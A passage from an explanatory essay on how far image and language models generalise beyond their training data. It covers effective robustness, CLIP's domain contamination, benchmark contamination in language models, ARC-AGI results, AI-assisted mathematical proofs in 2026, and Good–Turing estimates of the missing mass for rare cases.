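Miller and colleagues describe a simple setting that produces such a line. Two classes form two round clouds of points in a space with many dimensions. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by α, multiplies their spread by γ, and also pushes their centres in a random direction. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the one that any given classifier relies on, so the push has little effect. What remains is the same for every linear classifier:

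Φ⁻¹(accuracy on shifted data) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(accuracy on familiar data)

For example, if α/γ is 0.7, classifiers with 75%, 90% and 99% accuracy on familiar data get about 68%, 82% and 95% on shifted data.

This result assumes that the classifier has no information about the direction of the shift. A model whose pretraining data include examples of the shift may rise above the line, as supporters of coverage would predict. More data from the original source does not have this effect. When Miller and colleagues trained models on random subsets of CIFAR-10, from 1% to 80% of the data, the models moved only along the line.

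### Measuring robustness beyond the line

A classifier can therefore do better on shifted data either by moving up the line or by rising above it. Effective robustness measures only the rise. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, define it for a model *f* as

ρ(f) = acc_shifted(f) − β(acc_familiar(f))

where β is the accuracy on shifted data that the line predicts. Researchers get β by fitting the line to ordinary ImageNet models. A typical ImageNet model with 75% accuracy on the original test gets about 63% on ImageNetV2. If another model also has 75% on the original test but gets 69% on ImageNetV2, its effective robustness is 6 points.

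Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models, 86 of which had a feature intended to make them robust. Most of these features gave no effective robustness on natural shifts, meaning new, unaltered photographs. Only more varied training data helped on several natural shifts, and the gains were small. A network trained on 11,000 ImageNet categories instead of 1,000 gained 2.1 points, and several trained on a billion Instagram images gained 1.5. Another network, trained on 300 million images, had slightly negative effective robustness, so a large dataset was evidently not enough.

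### When the two accuracies trade off

This linear relationship does not hold for every shift. Miller and colleagues found exceptions, including Camelyon17, where the task is to detect tumours in tissue images from a hospital that supplied no training data. Models that were 95% accurate on images from the training hospitals ranged from about 50% accuracy, no better than guessing, to 95% on images from the new one.

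Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found that accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on unfamiliar data can move in opposite directions. They retrained only the last layer of networks already trained on Camelyon17, for one to ten passes through the data. With more passes, accuracy tended to rise slightly on the familiar hospitals and fall on the new one. They then trained sets of classifiers with a penalty that pushed each to rely on different features. Across these classifiers, accuracy on the new hospital first rose with accuracy on the familiar ones, then fell. They also found trade-offs in four of five other datasets, including one in which a model sorts the abstracts of scientific papers from a later period.

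A shortcut such as the grass behind the cows can produce this pattern, because relying on it more raises accuracy in training and lowers it in use. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) identifies another cause, the combination of noisy training data and irrelevant "nuisance" features.

Teney and colleagues think that earlier studies missed these trade-offs because they trained every model for the same long time, or kept only those with the best accuracy on familiar data, which left out the models that would have revealed them. A developer who selects models this way can also miss the best one for a new hospital. Teney and colleagues doubt that scale alone would help, since more samples from a biased source have the same bias. The trade-offs do not refute the regular results on ImageNetV2, where the shift is mild, but a developer has to check that the line holds before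 relying on it.

### Why CLIP rose above the line

CLIP learns from pairs of images and captions. It converts each image and caption into a list of numbers, and training moves the lists for a matching image and caption closer together and the lists for mismatched ones apart. To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and chooses the closest. It can therefore classify ImageNet's test images without training on ImageNet's labelled examples, which researchers call *zero-shot* classification.

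*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* reports that, without further training, CLIP models closed up to 75% of the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and average accuracy on seven datasets with natural distribution shifts. Fitting a simple classifier to CLIP's features using ImageNet's training set raised accuracy on ImageNet by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy on the shifted datasets fell slightly. Accuracy rose on ImageNetV2, the dataset most like ImageNet, but fell by 2.8 points on sketches and 4.7 points on ImageNet-R, a collection of art, cartoons and other renditions.

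CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways at once, so its robustness could have come from something other than its data. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested five possible causes:

- **The size of the training set.** Earlier experiments had already shown that training on random subsets of a dataset leaves models on the same line.
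- **Captions during training.** The researchers recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet pictures. They trained one model on the captions and another on ordinary category labels, using the same pictures. Both followed roughly the same line, well below CLIP.
- **The wording of the phrases used in testing.** Some wordings raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy, and mixing in random guesses had the same effect.
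- **The training objective.** Other methods that learn by comparing matching and non-matching pairs gave little or no effective robustness when trained on ImageNet.
- **The choice of images.** Models trained on YFCC, a varied collection of Flickr pictures, had higher effective robustness than models trained on ImageNet.

The YFCC experiment also showed that the language mattered little. Fang and colleagues trained a network on 15 million pictures without their captions, then taught it categories using the 11% of pictures whose captions contained exactly one ImageNet category name. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on shifted sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on all the pictures and captions. They concluded that the choice of images explains nearly all of CLIP's robustness. Captions help indirectly, because they let developers use varied images that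 nobody has sorted into categories.

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) later qualified this a little in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* They trained CLIP models and ordinary classifiers on the same mixtures of photographs and drawings. Both became more robust as the mixtures became more varied, but the CLIP models were consistently more robust than the classifiers, so the training method may also contribute.

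### Removing the closest matches

If the images are responsible, their variety might teach a network features that also work on unfamiliar kinds of picture, or they might include so many sketches that a sketch test is no longer out-of-distribution for CLIP. OpenAI has not released CLIP's training images, but researchers can train their own versions on LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images. About 3.1% of the images in the ImageNet sketch test have near-duplicates in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set.

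Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, removed far more than the near-duplicates. They started with about 200 million LAION images, after thinning out repetitive ones, and added ImageNet's training pictures. They measured the similarity of two images by comparing CLIP's representations of them. For each test sketch, they removed every LAION image that was more similar to it than the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set.

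This removed 8.3 million images. A CLIP model trained on the rest scored 44.8% on the sketches, down from 50.2%. An ImageNet model with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs would have scored about 14%, so the CLIP model still had about 30 points of effective robustness, and similar training images explained only a small part of the original advantage. They did help, since the original model got 69% of the sketches with duplicates in its training data right, but only 35% of those with no close counterpart there.

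However, the rule removed individual images rather than all sketches. If the test included a sketch of a dog, the rule would remove very similar sketches of dogs but leave sketches of cats and chairs in the training data. The researchers acknowledged this and said a stricter test would need a classifier that could recognise an image's style.

### Domain contamination

*Domain contamination* occurs when training data contains the kind of picture that a test treats as new, even if it contains no copies of the test pictures. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues built the style classifier that had been missing and used it to measure the effect (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024).

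1. One of the researchers labelled 19,000 random LAION images by hand. An image counted as "natural" if it kept fine texture, as most photographs do, and as a "rendition" if its textures were flat or simplified, as in most sketches and cartoons. Mixed and unclear cases counted as "ambiguous".
2. The researchers used 13,000 of these images to adapt a larger CLIP model that could already recognise many kinds of picture. They compared several versions and kept one for detecting natural images and another for detecting renditions.
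3. They set both to accept an image only when very confident, so that 98% of accepted images in a validation set were correct. At this setting, the first classifier accepted only 41% of the natural images.
4. They ran both classifiers on 200 million LAION images. This gave them 57 million natural images, called LAION-Natural, and 16 million renditions, called LAION-Rendition. They left out the remaining 64%.

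The classifiers also showed that at least 6.4% of the images in the set from the 2023 experiment were still renditions after its closest matches were removed. The standard tests needed cleaning too, because about 10% of a sample of 1,000 pictures from a well-known test set of paintings were natural images by the researchers' criteria. The researchers removed such pictures from the test sets, then trained small CLIP models from scratch on four training sets of about 57 million images each. The accuracies below are averages over several cleaned test sets.

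| Training images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.72% | 17.81% |
| 13 million replaced by renditions | 38.97% | 40.78% |
| 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.58% | 42.07% |
| Random LAION images | 36.99% | 39.58% |

Replacing 13 million natural training images with sketches and other renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on natural images by less than one point. When CLIP was trained without renditions, it lost most of its advantage on them, and its effective robustness on them was much closer to that of an ImageNet model.

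Adding more natural images did not close the gap. Mayilvahanan and colleagues compared models trained only on natural images with models trained on equally many random LAION images, using datasets of 4 million to 57 million images. At every size, the natural-image models were about 40% as accurate as the LAION models on most rendition tests, so the researchers expect the result to hold for larger datasets.

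The experiment did not control which objects appeared in each set, so LAION-Rendition may have contained more useful examples of some test categories. The classifier also probably missed a few renditions and left them in LAION-Natural, in which case 17.81% overstates what the model learned from natural images alone. Neither problem seems large enough to explain a 23-point difference.

For shifts from one set of photographs to another, however, such as unusual viewpoints and backgrounds, models trained only on natural images had about the same effective robustness as models trained on all of LAION. Web photographs are more varied than ImageNet's, and this variety seems to help with unfamiliar photographs. But the experiment didn't remove photographs with unusual viewpoints from the training data, so this benefit may also come from coverage.

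The results support the coverage argument as practical advice, since a developer who wants a model to recognise drawings can add them to the training data with little loss of its other abilities. But they weaken the idea that enough variety of any kind prepares a model for kinds of images it has never seen. CLIP's success on sketches doesn't show that it will cope with a kind of image missing from the web, because the sketch test was largely in-distribution.

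### How photographs reduce the need for drawings

Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who reported the fall to 17.81%, also added increasing numbers of renditions to sets of natural images of various sizes. Models trained on more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. Apparently, a network learns a good deal about what cows and chairs look like from photographs, and then needs only a modest number of drawings to apply this knowledge to drawings.

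The 17.81% itself is also evidence of transfer, since each test has at least 200 categories and random guessing would get less than 1%. The density-ratio bound does not account for this transfer. In practice, a model may need much less data for a new kind of image than it did for the original kind. Some data of the new kind is still important, since adding a few renditions raised accuracy on renditions more than adding a much larger number of photographs did.

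The researchers also looked for the ratio of renditions to natural images that gave the best accuracy on both kinds, keeping the total dataset size fixed. They report a best range of 1:3 to 1:1 in the main text but 1:1 to 3:1 in a figure caption, and the two ranges overlap only at 1:1.

Kempf and colleagues tested whether training on other styles of drawing can make up for a style missing from the training data. They trained CLIP models on photographs plus various combinations of clip art, infographics, paintings, quick doodles and sketches, keeping the training sets similar in total size. They then tested the models on sketches from a fixed group of categories, letting them choose answers from a longer list.

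| Added to the photographs | Accuracy on the test sketches |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.5% |
| Other styles, no sketches | 30.1% |
| Other styles, and sketches of other categories on the answer list | 28.1% |
| Other styles, and sketches of categories not on the answer list | 36.9% |
| Other styles, and sketches that included the tested categories | 44.3% |

Adding other styles gave a little over two fifths of the improvement that came from adding everything. Adding sketches of only some of the possible answers gave slightly lower accuracy than adding no sketches. Kempf and colleagues suspected a shortcut, in which the model learns that a sketch always shows a category it has seen sketched, and so picks those categories too often. Accuracy rose to 36.9% when the sketches instead showed objects that were not possible answers, which fits this explanation. A developer who covers a new style for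 only a few categories could therefore make the model less accurate.

Transfer also has limits. Models that had not trained on doodles of the tested categories failed to recognize them, however many other styles they had trained on. Kempf and colleagues found that these quick drawings, made of a few rough lines, share few internal features with the other styles, so the models had little to reuse.

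### Newer models and stranger distortions

These controlled experiments all used small models, partly because each comparison requires training a model from scratch. The 2024 study alone trained about 28 CLIP models, using roughly 8,000 hours of processor time. The conclusions about domain contamination and about mixing photographs with drawings therefore come from models far smaller than the leading ones. Larger models might transfer more from photographs to drawings. The ratio was stable between 4 million and 57 million images, but this doesn't show whether it would stay stable with larger models.

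Outside researchers cannot retrain a company's closed model on data without drawings, but they can test it on pictures that the web is unlikely to contain. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) does this because the artificial distortions in an older test, ImageNet-C, no longer count as new, since blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures are common on the web. Models in the study averaged about 60% or more on ImageNet-C.

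LAION-C has six stranger distortions, each at five strengths. One rebuilds a picture from tiles that are unrelated pictures of a similar colour, another breaks it into bent vertical lines, and a third alternately brightens and darkens the squares of a grid. Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models, two multimodal (text and image) models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 19 people, who saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and chose one of 16 categories. Average accuracy was much lower than on ImageNet-C and varied more between models, and the two multimodal models also struggled. Still, the best models matched or outperformed the best people, whereas people had done better than models in earlier comparisons.

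This is the best sign here that large image models can handle something beyond their training data. But the evidence that the distortions are new to them is indirect. By a standard measure based on CLIP's features, LAION-C's distance from LAION is about 70, compared with 40 for ImageNet-C. Li and colleagues also cite the models' lower accuracy, but a familiar test can also be hard. The objects themselves were familiar, since the undistorted pictures came from ImageNet and many of the models had been trained further on it.

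GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024, so little can be inferred from their scores about current multimodal models. It is also unclear how far robustness to artificial distortions carries over to natural shifts. Among the ImageNet models that Taori and colleagues tested, the first was at best a weak predictor of the second. A high score on LAION-C is therefore weak evidence that a model will work on images from an unfamiliar hospital.

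## How far broad text training carries language models

Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured how much CLIP's performance depended on drawings by removing them from a public dataset and training again. Outsiders can't do this with a leading language model, because its training text is secret and a training run costs far too much to repeat. Test questions can also be harder to find in text than sketches are among photographs, because the same maths problem may appear as an exact copy, a translation, a forum thread about the solution, or an exercise with different names and numbers. When a language model answers a question that looks new, it may have gone beyond its training distribution or trained on a close variant of the question.

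### Looking for test questions in training text

Developers usually clean their training data by searching for strings it shares with a test. GPT-3's developers looked for shared runs of 13 words, and GPT-4's looked for shared stretches of 50 characters. Neither search finds a reworded question. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) notes that paraphrases, fragments of solutions, discussions and machine-written text can all remain after the original questions are gone.

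Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, measured how common this is in Olmo 3, a language model whose developers publish its training data. They define a *semantic duplicate* as a training text that shares the logical core of a test question, so that learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. They searched for them as follows:

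1. They converted about 260 gigabytes of training text into lists of numbers that place passages with similar meanings close together. This covered all the data from the later stages of training and a 1% sample of the pretraining data.
2. For each test question, they took the closest 0.1% of passages in each dataset and picked 100 of these, either the nearest or a random sample.
3. One language model judged whether each passage was a semantic duplicate, and a stronger one rechecked those it had flagged. Compared with 190 pairs that the researchers labelled by hand, the first judge wrongly flagged at most 5.5% of the unrelated pairs but missed up to 30% of one kind of real duplicate.

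Every question in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76% of the questions from CodeForces, a programming competition. The researchers then tested several developers' filters on these duplicates. The best single filter removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates. All the filters together removed 10.9% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP duplicates. The researchers also found exact copies of about half of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, in data for Olmo's reinforcement learning, an error that Olmo's developers have since fixed.

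The figure for MBPP is less worrying than it seems. One of its exercises is to write a function that flattens a nested list, and any large collection of code will contain many such functions. The definition also counts training texts that solve a more general problem. A test of basic skills is almost certain to have duplicates in a broad corpus, and a supporter of coverage would say that the corpus is meant to include them.

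The more important question is whether training on duplicates raises scores on questions that have none. Spiesberger and colleagues tested this with MuSR, a set of stories that require several steps of reasoning. They trained Olmo 3 further on rewritten versions of half the questions. Accuracy on the other half rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%, the same gain as on the half with duplicates. Accuracy on a separate test of detective stories stayed at about 28%. They call this *shallow generalisation*, because the gain reaches the rest of the benchmark but not a related one. However, random guessing scores 24% on the detective stories, so that test could barely have shown an improvement. But training on duplicates of MBPP raised accuracy on another set of Python exercises from 55% to 67%.

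In a more realistic experiment, only 500 of 10,000 training examples were rewritten MuSR questions. After ten passes through the data, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher than models trained on clean data, even on questions with no duplicates in the training set. For Olmo 3, more than half of that gap came from the clean model getting worse during training. The researchers took the duplication rate from MBPP, and they found no natural duplicates of MuSR in their search. The experiment therefore shows what this amount of contamination would do, not that published MuSR scores are inflated.

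Spiesberger and colleagues raise the objection to their own project that developers may no longer care about out-of-distribution generalisation if they can bring all common tasks in-distribution. A benchmark score contaminated by training data may be a good predictor of performance on common tasks, but it is a poor one for tasks unlike any in the training data.

### Familiar and unfamiliar versions of one task

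Researchers who can't inspect the training data can still compare two tasks that are equally difficult but not equally common on the web, as *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) does. One task was to decode a cipher that shifts every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The procedure is the same for any sentence, but GPT-4 got 51% right when the answer was a likely English sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one. It was also much better at multiplying a number by 9/5 and adding 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, than at multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31.

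Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, tested language models on familiar tasks with altered rules. For example, 14 + 17 is 31 in ordinary arithmetic but 32 in base 9, where a new column starts at nine instead of ten. The researchers asked separate questions to check that models had understood each altered rule. Models did better than chance on most of the altered tasks but clearly worse than on the originals, and they handled bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, better than bases 9 and 11. This suggests that the models' skill at addition was partly specific to the way people usually write numbers.

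*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned school maths problems into templates and filled in new names and numbers. Most models lost some accuracy, though part of the drop could come from new numbers making the sums harder. Adding an irrelevant remark had a stronger effect, lowering accuracy by up to 65%. For example, when a counting problem mentioned that some of the fruit was smaller than average, models often subtracted the small fruit.

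These scores are now out of date. In 2024, OpenAI's o1, the first widely used model trained to reason at length before answering, did much better on the rare versions of McCoy's tasks. Familiarity had a smaller effect on o1, but its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely. A current agent can also write a ten-line program that decodes every shift equally well. Altered versions of textbook tasks are therefore a weak test of 2026 models, and researchers have moved to tasks where the model has to discover the rule.

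Another approach is to train a small model from scratch, so that its training data is fully known. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, trained small transformers on strings of letters. The models learned to apply operations such as shifting each letter along the alphabet or rearranging the letters, and to write out the intermediate steps, which researchers call *chain-of-thought*. They were perfect on the kinds of problem in their training data, but almost never right on new combinations of the same operations. They also failed on strings slightly longer or shorter than those in training. Training on a very small number of examples of the new kind fixed most of these failures.

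The paper calls chain-of-thought a "mirage" beyond the training distribution, but its evidence doesn't support so strong a conclusion. Training on a couple of operations does little to teach a model that operations can combine freely. Moisio and colleagues largely fixed a similar problem by adding variety. The quick repair also suggests that the models had learned the operations and needed only a little more information about how to use them.

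### Whether prediction can go beyond its corpus

It may seem odd that the likelihood of a sentence affects a mechanical task, but it follows from what pretraining rewards. Let p be the distribution of text in the corpus and q the model's predictions. The average loss is then

loss = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

H(p) is the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can reduce. KL(p ‖ q) measures how far the model's predictions are from the corpus, and is zero only if q equals p. A larger model and more computation can push this second term towards zero. If it reached zero, the model would imitate the corpus perfectly, and further scaling on the same text would not improve its predictions.

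Some people conclude that pretraining can never take a model past what the web contains. Suppose someone in 2025 had prompted a perfect predictor of web text with "Here is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis". On the web, an amateur's mistaken proof nearly always followed such words, so the predictor would have written a mistaken proof too, even if a correct one could somehow be worked out from its internal numbers. Careful prompting can steer a model towards the better parts of the corpus, but no part of it contained a correct proof.

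Predicting text can require more skill than writing it. Someone who writes "8,051 = 83 × 97" on a web page may have started with the two factors and multiplied them. A model that has to predict what comes after the equals sign must factor 8,051, which is harder. More generally, text is evidence about the processes that produced it, including human reasoning, and a model that learned those processes could in principle combine skills that no single author had. But many different processes could have produced the same text, so the no-free-lunch argument applies again.

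The more important reply is that developers no longer stop at prediction. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts and a scoring rule rewards the good ones, so the target is no longer the web. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model. If π₀(y | x) is the pretrained model's probability of giving answer y to problem x, r is the reward, and β sets the strength of the penalty, the best possible result is

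π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · e^(r/β)

Suppose the right answer earns a reward of 1, all others earn 0, and β is 0.1. A right answer that started with a probability of 0.1% ends up at about 96%, even if answers to the problem on the web are usually wrong. But one that started at one in a trillion stays negligible, which is the limit that Chen and colleagues described with their coverage profile.

Checking the work in stages greatly relaxes the limit. Suppose a proof needs 20 steps and the model finds each one with probability 10%. Writing the whole proof at once would take 10²⁰ attempts on average. If a checker can confirm each step before the model moves on, the model needs only about 200 attempts at single steps. The finished proof may be unlike anything in the corpus, although each step was moderately likely given the steps before it. Real proofs are harder than this because a checker can confirm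 that a step is valid but not that it helps complete the proof.

The argument about prediction therefore holds for pretraining alone, but fails once there is a way to tell good attempts from bad. Performance is then limited by how well attempts can be judged. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view from the results of their competition. They think a field can be reliably automated if the pretraining data cover enough knowledge of it and the task gives feedback that a program can verify. They also think that AI reasoning is tied to knowledge in a way that human reasoning is not.

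### A benchmark built to resist preparation

Chollet designed ARC-AGI so that nobody could prepare for its puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, up to 30 squares on a side, in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has two attempts to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, written by a person, and solving it requires only what young children know about objects, shapes and counting. The puzzles used for final scoring are private. In the second version, ARC-AGI-2, each puzzle was solved by at least two ordinary people with no training.

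The best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24% of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using large amounts of synthetic data and extra training on each puzzle. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Yi-Chia Chen's system solved 91.25% in the results of 4 December 2026, and that three other teams passed 85%. Entries have to run offline. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87% on the public leaderboard. Several copies of an open language model each write and test small programs that might turn a puzzle's input grid into its output grid. Another agent inspects the programs and revises the answers.

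The benchmark got into training even though the puzzles were kept private. ARC puzzles reach a model as grids of digits, and Chollet and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 3 no information about colours. Its written reasoning nevertheless matched 3 to green and 6 to magenta, as ARC does. They infer that ARC data are well represented in the model, and that a benchmark can be "overfit" when its public and private puzzles are too alike, though they can't say how much this raised the scores. This resembles the shallow generalisation in the MuSR experiment. But training data can't explain everything, because in 2025 a tiny network called CompressARC, trained only on the puzzle it was solving, solved 20% of the first version's evaluation puzzles and 4% of the second's.

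ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and a list of legal actions, but is not told the rules or the goal. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the benchmark, keeps some games hidden so that nobody can memorise them. The score compares the number of actions a model takes on each level with the number people took on their first attempt. A score of 100% means finishing every level at least as efficiently as those people did.

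| Date (2026) | Model | Standard set-up | With provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best verified model at launch | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The early rows come from Zeng, Wang and colleagues' *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*; the September row comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*; and the rest come from Faisal. In the standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The provider adapter also preserves the model's earlier reasoning between moves and compresses long histories.

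Much of GPT-5.6 Sol's apparent inability to handle novelty on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark was loss of memory. In July, its scores had looked like good evidence for the coverage view, because the model had settled the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-open problem in mathematics, but could hardly play a simple game that was missing from its training data. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) then tested the same model with settings that let it keep its reasoning between moves. It finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level in the standard set-up. Anyone who attributes a failure to unfamiliar data should first rule out ordinary causes like this one.

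Memory doesn't explain the rise from 0.5% to 81.2%, because the standard set-up was available throughout. ARC Prize observed that GPT-6 Astra wrote down the mechanics of each game as logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the state and plan moves. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. A system that only interpolated between stored games could not do this in games it had never seen. The scores can't show how much the developers had trained their models on similar games. The test games were hidden, so the models could not have memorised them, but they could have learned from similar games to explore, guess a rule and test it.

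That would still be a real ability, but it is unclear how far it extends. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting results on a related control benchmark alongside each target benchmark. ARC-AGI-3 would need a control too, such as a kind of unfamiliar task that no developer had reason to prepare for. Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans a fourth version for early 2027 that will focus on tasks that require inventing new ideas.

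### The new mathematics of 2026

Open problems are an unusually clean test of generalization, because their solutions can't be in the training text, even as a paraphrase, unless someone published one and nobody noticed. In 2026, AI models solved several open problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades.

In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture. Paul Erdős had conjectured in 1946 that, for a set of points in a plane, the maximum number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only barely faster than the number of points. Nine outside mathematicians verified the disproof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026).

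By July, Anthropic's Fable had helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns maps that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another. Roughly, the conjecture says that if a certain measure of how such a map stretches space has the same non-zero value everywhere, another polynomial map must undo it. The counterexample shows that this is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), noted that it is extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force. To verify it, one can calculate the measure and then show that two different inputs give the same output, which no map can undo.

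If Tao is right that blind search would almost certainly have failed, a checker and a lot of computation are not enough to explain the discovery. The model's suggestions must also have been far better than random, so it had learned something in training about where to look.

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, tightly limits how much the number of primes below a given value can differ from a known estimate. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved it. He released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checkers. The Mathlib Initiative, which supports Lean's main mathematics library, and the organisation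 that develops Lean both endorsed the proof.

These results refute the simplest version of the claim that language models only reproduce their corpus, but they are compatible with a more careful version, that the models recombine known ideas in a field that suits them unusually well. Mathematicians have written down their methods in great detail, so the training text covers those methods densely, and proof-checkers provide the reliable check that reinforcement learning and search need. A machine can also try more combinations than people can. Ten thousand known techniques form about 50 million pairs and 170 billion triples, far more than mathematicians could ever try. The history of the Riemann proof fits this reading fairly well. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge described guiding the search from a simpler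 setting to one where two ideas might work together, and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

Those who see real novelty can accept all these facts. Human mathematicians had the same literature, and even the strongest of them failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis for more than 160 years. Most human discoveries also combine existing ideas, and we credit people for seeing which combination works. If "recombination" includes finding a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, it is hard to say what it excludes, which was the commenter's complaint about Howard's use of "interpolation".

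Part of this dispute is about words, but the content of the proofs would be the most direct evidence on the rest. A proof that depends on a concept missing from the earlier literature would be strong evidence of novelty, especially if mathematicians then find the concept useful elsewhere, while a long chain of standard arguments would suggest recombination. Nobody can yet tell which describes the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran past 250,000 pages, which Alpöge himself called an "unreadable travesty of slop". The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is short enough to study, but it doesn't reveal the reasoning that led to it.

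Researchers could also train a model only on text from before some discovery and see whether it makes the discovery itself. This would rule out help from both the human guide and the later literature. But older text is scarce, so a failure might only mean that the model had too little data.

A record of failures would also help, because companies announce the problems their models solve but rarely publish the list of problems they tried. If the solved problems are mostly in fields with large literatures, while equally checkable problems in less covered fields remain unsolved, then success depends heavily on whether the training data covers the ingredients. If success depends mainly on whether a checker exists, coverage matters less than the recombination reading implies. ARC-AGI-3 is weak evidence for the second possibility, since its specific rules appear in no training corpus but every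 move gets a response. A field with a vast literature but no reliable way to check answers would test whether coverage is enough without a checker, and the proofs of 2026 provide no evidence about that.

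## What it costs to cover rare cases

The coverage argument holds only if the gaps in the training data shrink until they hardly matter. How fast they shrink depends on the *long tail*, the many kinds of case that are each rare but together make up a sizeable share of what occurs. For example, most drivers will eventually meet something as odd as a loose horse on a motorway, though few will meet that particular hazard.

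### The probability of meeting something new

Suppose a car company logs 10,000 obstructions that its cars have met and sorts them into kinds. The *missing mass* is the probability that the next obstruction is of a kind absent from the log. Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked on this problem in the 1940s at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, as *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) recounts. The Good–Turing estimate is

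missing mass ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once / number of cases seen

If the log has 660 kinds, and 440 of them occur once, the missing mass is about 440/10,000, or 4.4%.

To see why this works, we can add one more case and shuffle all 10,001, so that every case is equally likely to be last. The last case is of a new kind only if no other case shares its kind, so the probability that it is new equals the share of cases in the pile that are the only one of their kind.

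The estimate relies on the assumption that future cases come independently from the same source as the log, so it doesn't allow for distribution shift. It also depends on how finely the company sorts its obstructions. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015) proves that no method can reliably estimate the missing mass to within a small percentage error for every distribution. Good–Turing does work for heavy-tailed distributions, the relevant kind here.

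### How slowly the gap closes

In many datasets the frequency of the *k*-th commonest kind is roughly proportional to k^(−α), for some α above 1. If α is 1.5, the hundredth kind is 1,000 times rarer than the first. The missing mass then shrinks as follows:

1. A kind with probability *p* turns up about *np* times in *n* cases. The log therefore contains most kinds with *p* above 1/n and lacks most of the others.
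2. The frequency k^(−α) falls to about 1/n at rank n^(1/α), so the log covers roughly the n^(1/α) commonest kinds.
3. All the kinds beyond rank K have a total probability proportional to K^(−(α−1)). Putting n^(1/α) in place of K gives a missing mass proportional to n^(−(1 − 1/α)).

*Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (Ben-Hamou, Boucheron and Ohannessian, 2014) sets out the exact theory and a way to estimate α. As the log grows, the share of its kinds that occur exactly once approaches 1/α. In the example, 440 of the 660 kinds, or two thirds, occur exactly once, so α is about 1.5.

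Another 10,000 obstructions would then add about 390 new kinds to the log but lower the missing mass only from 4.4% to 3.5%. The company would need ten million obstructions to lower it to 0.44%.

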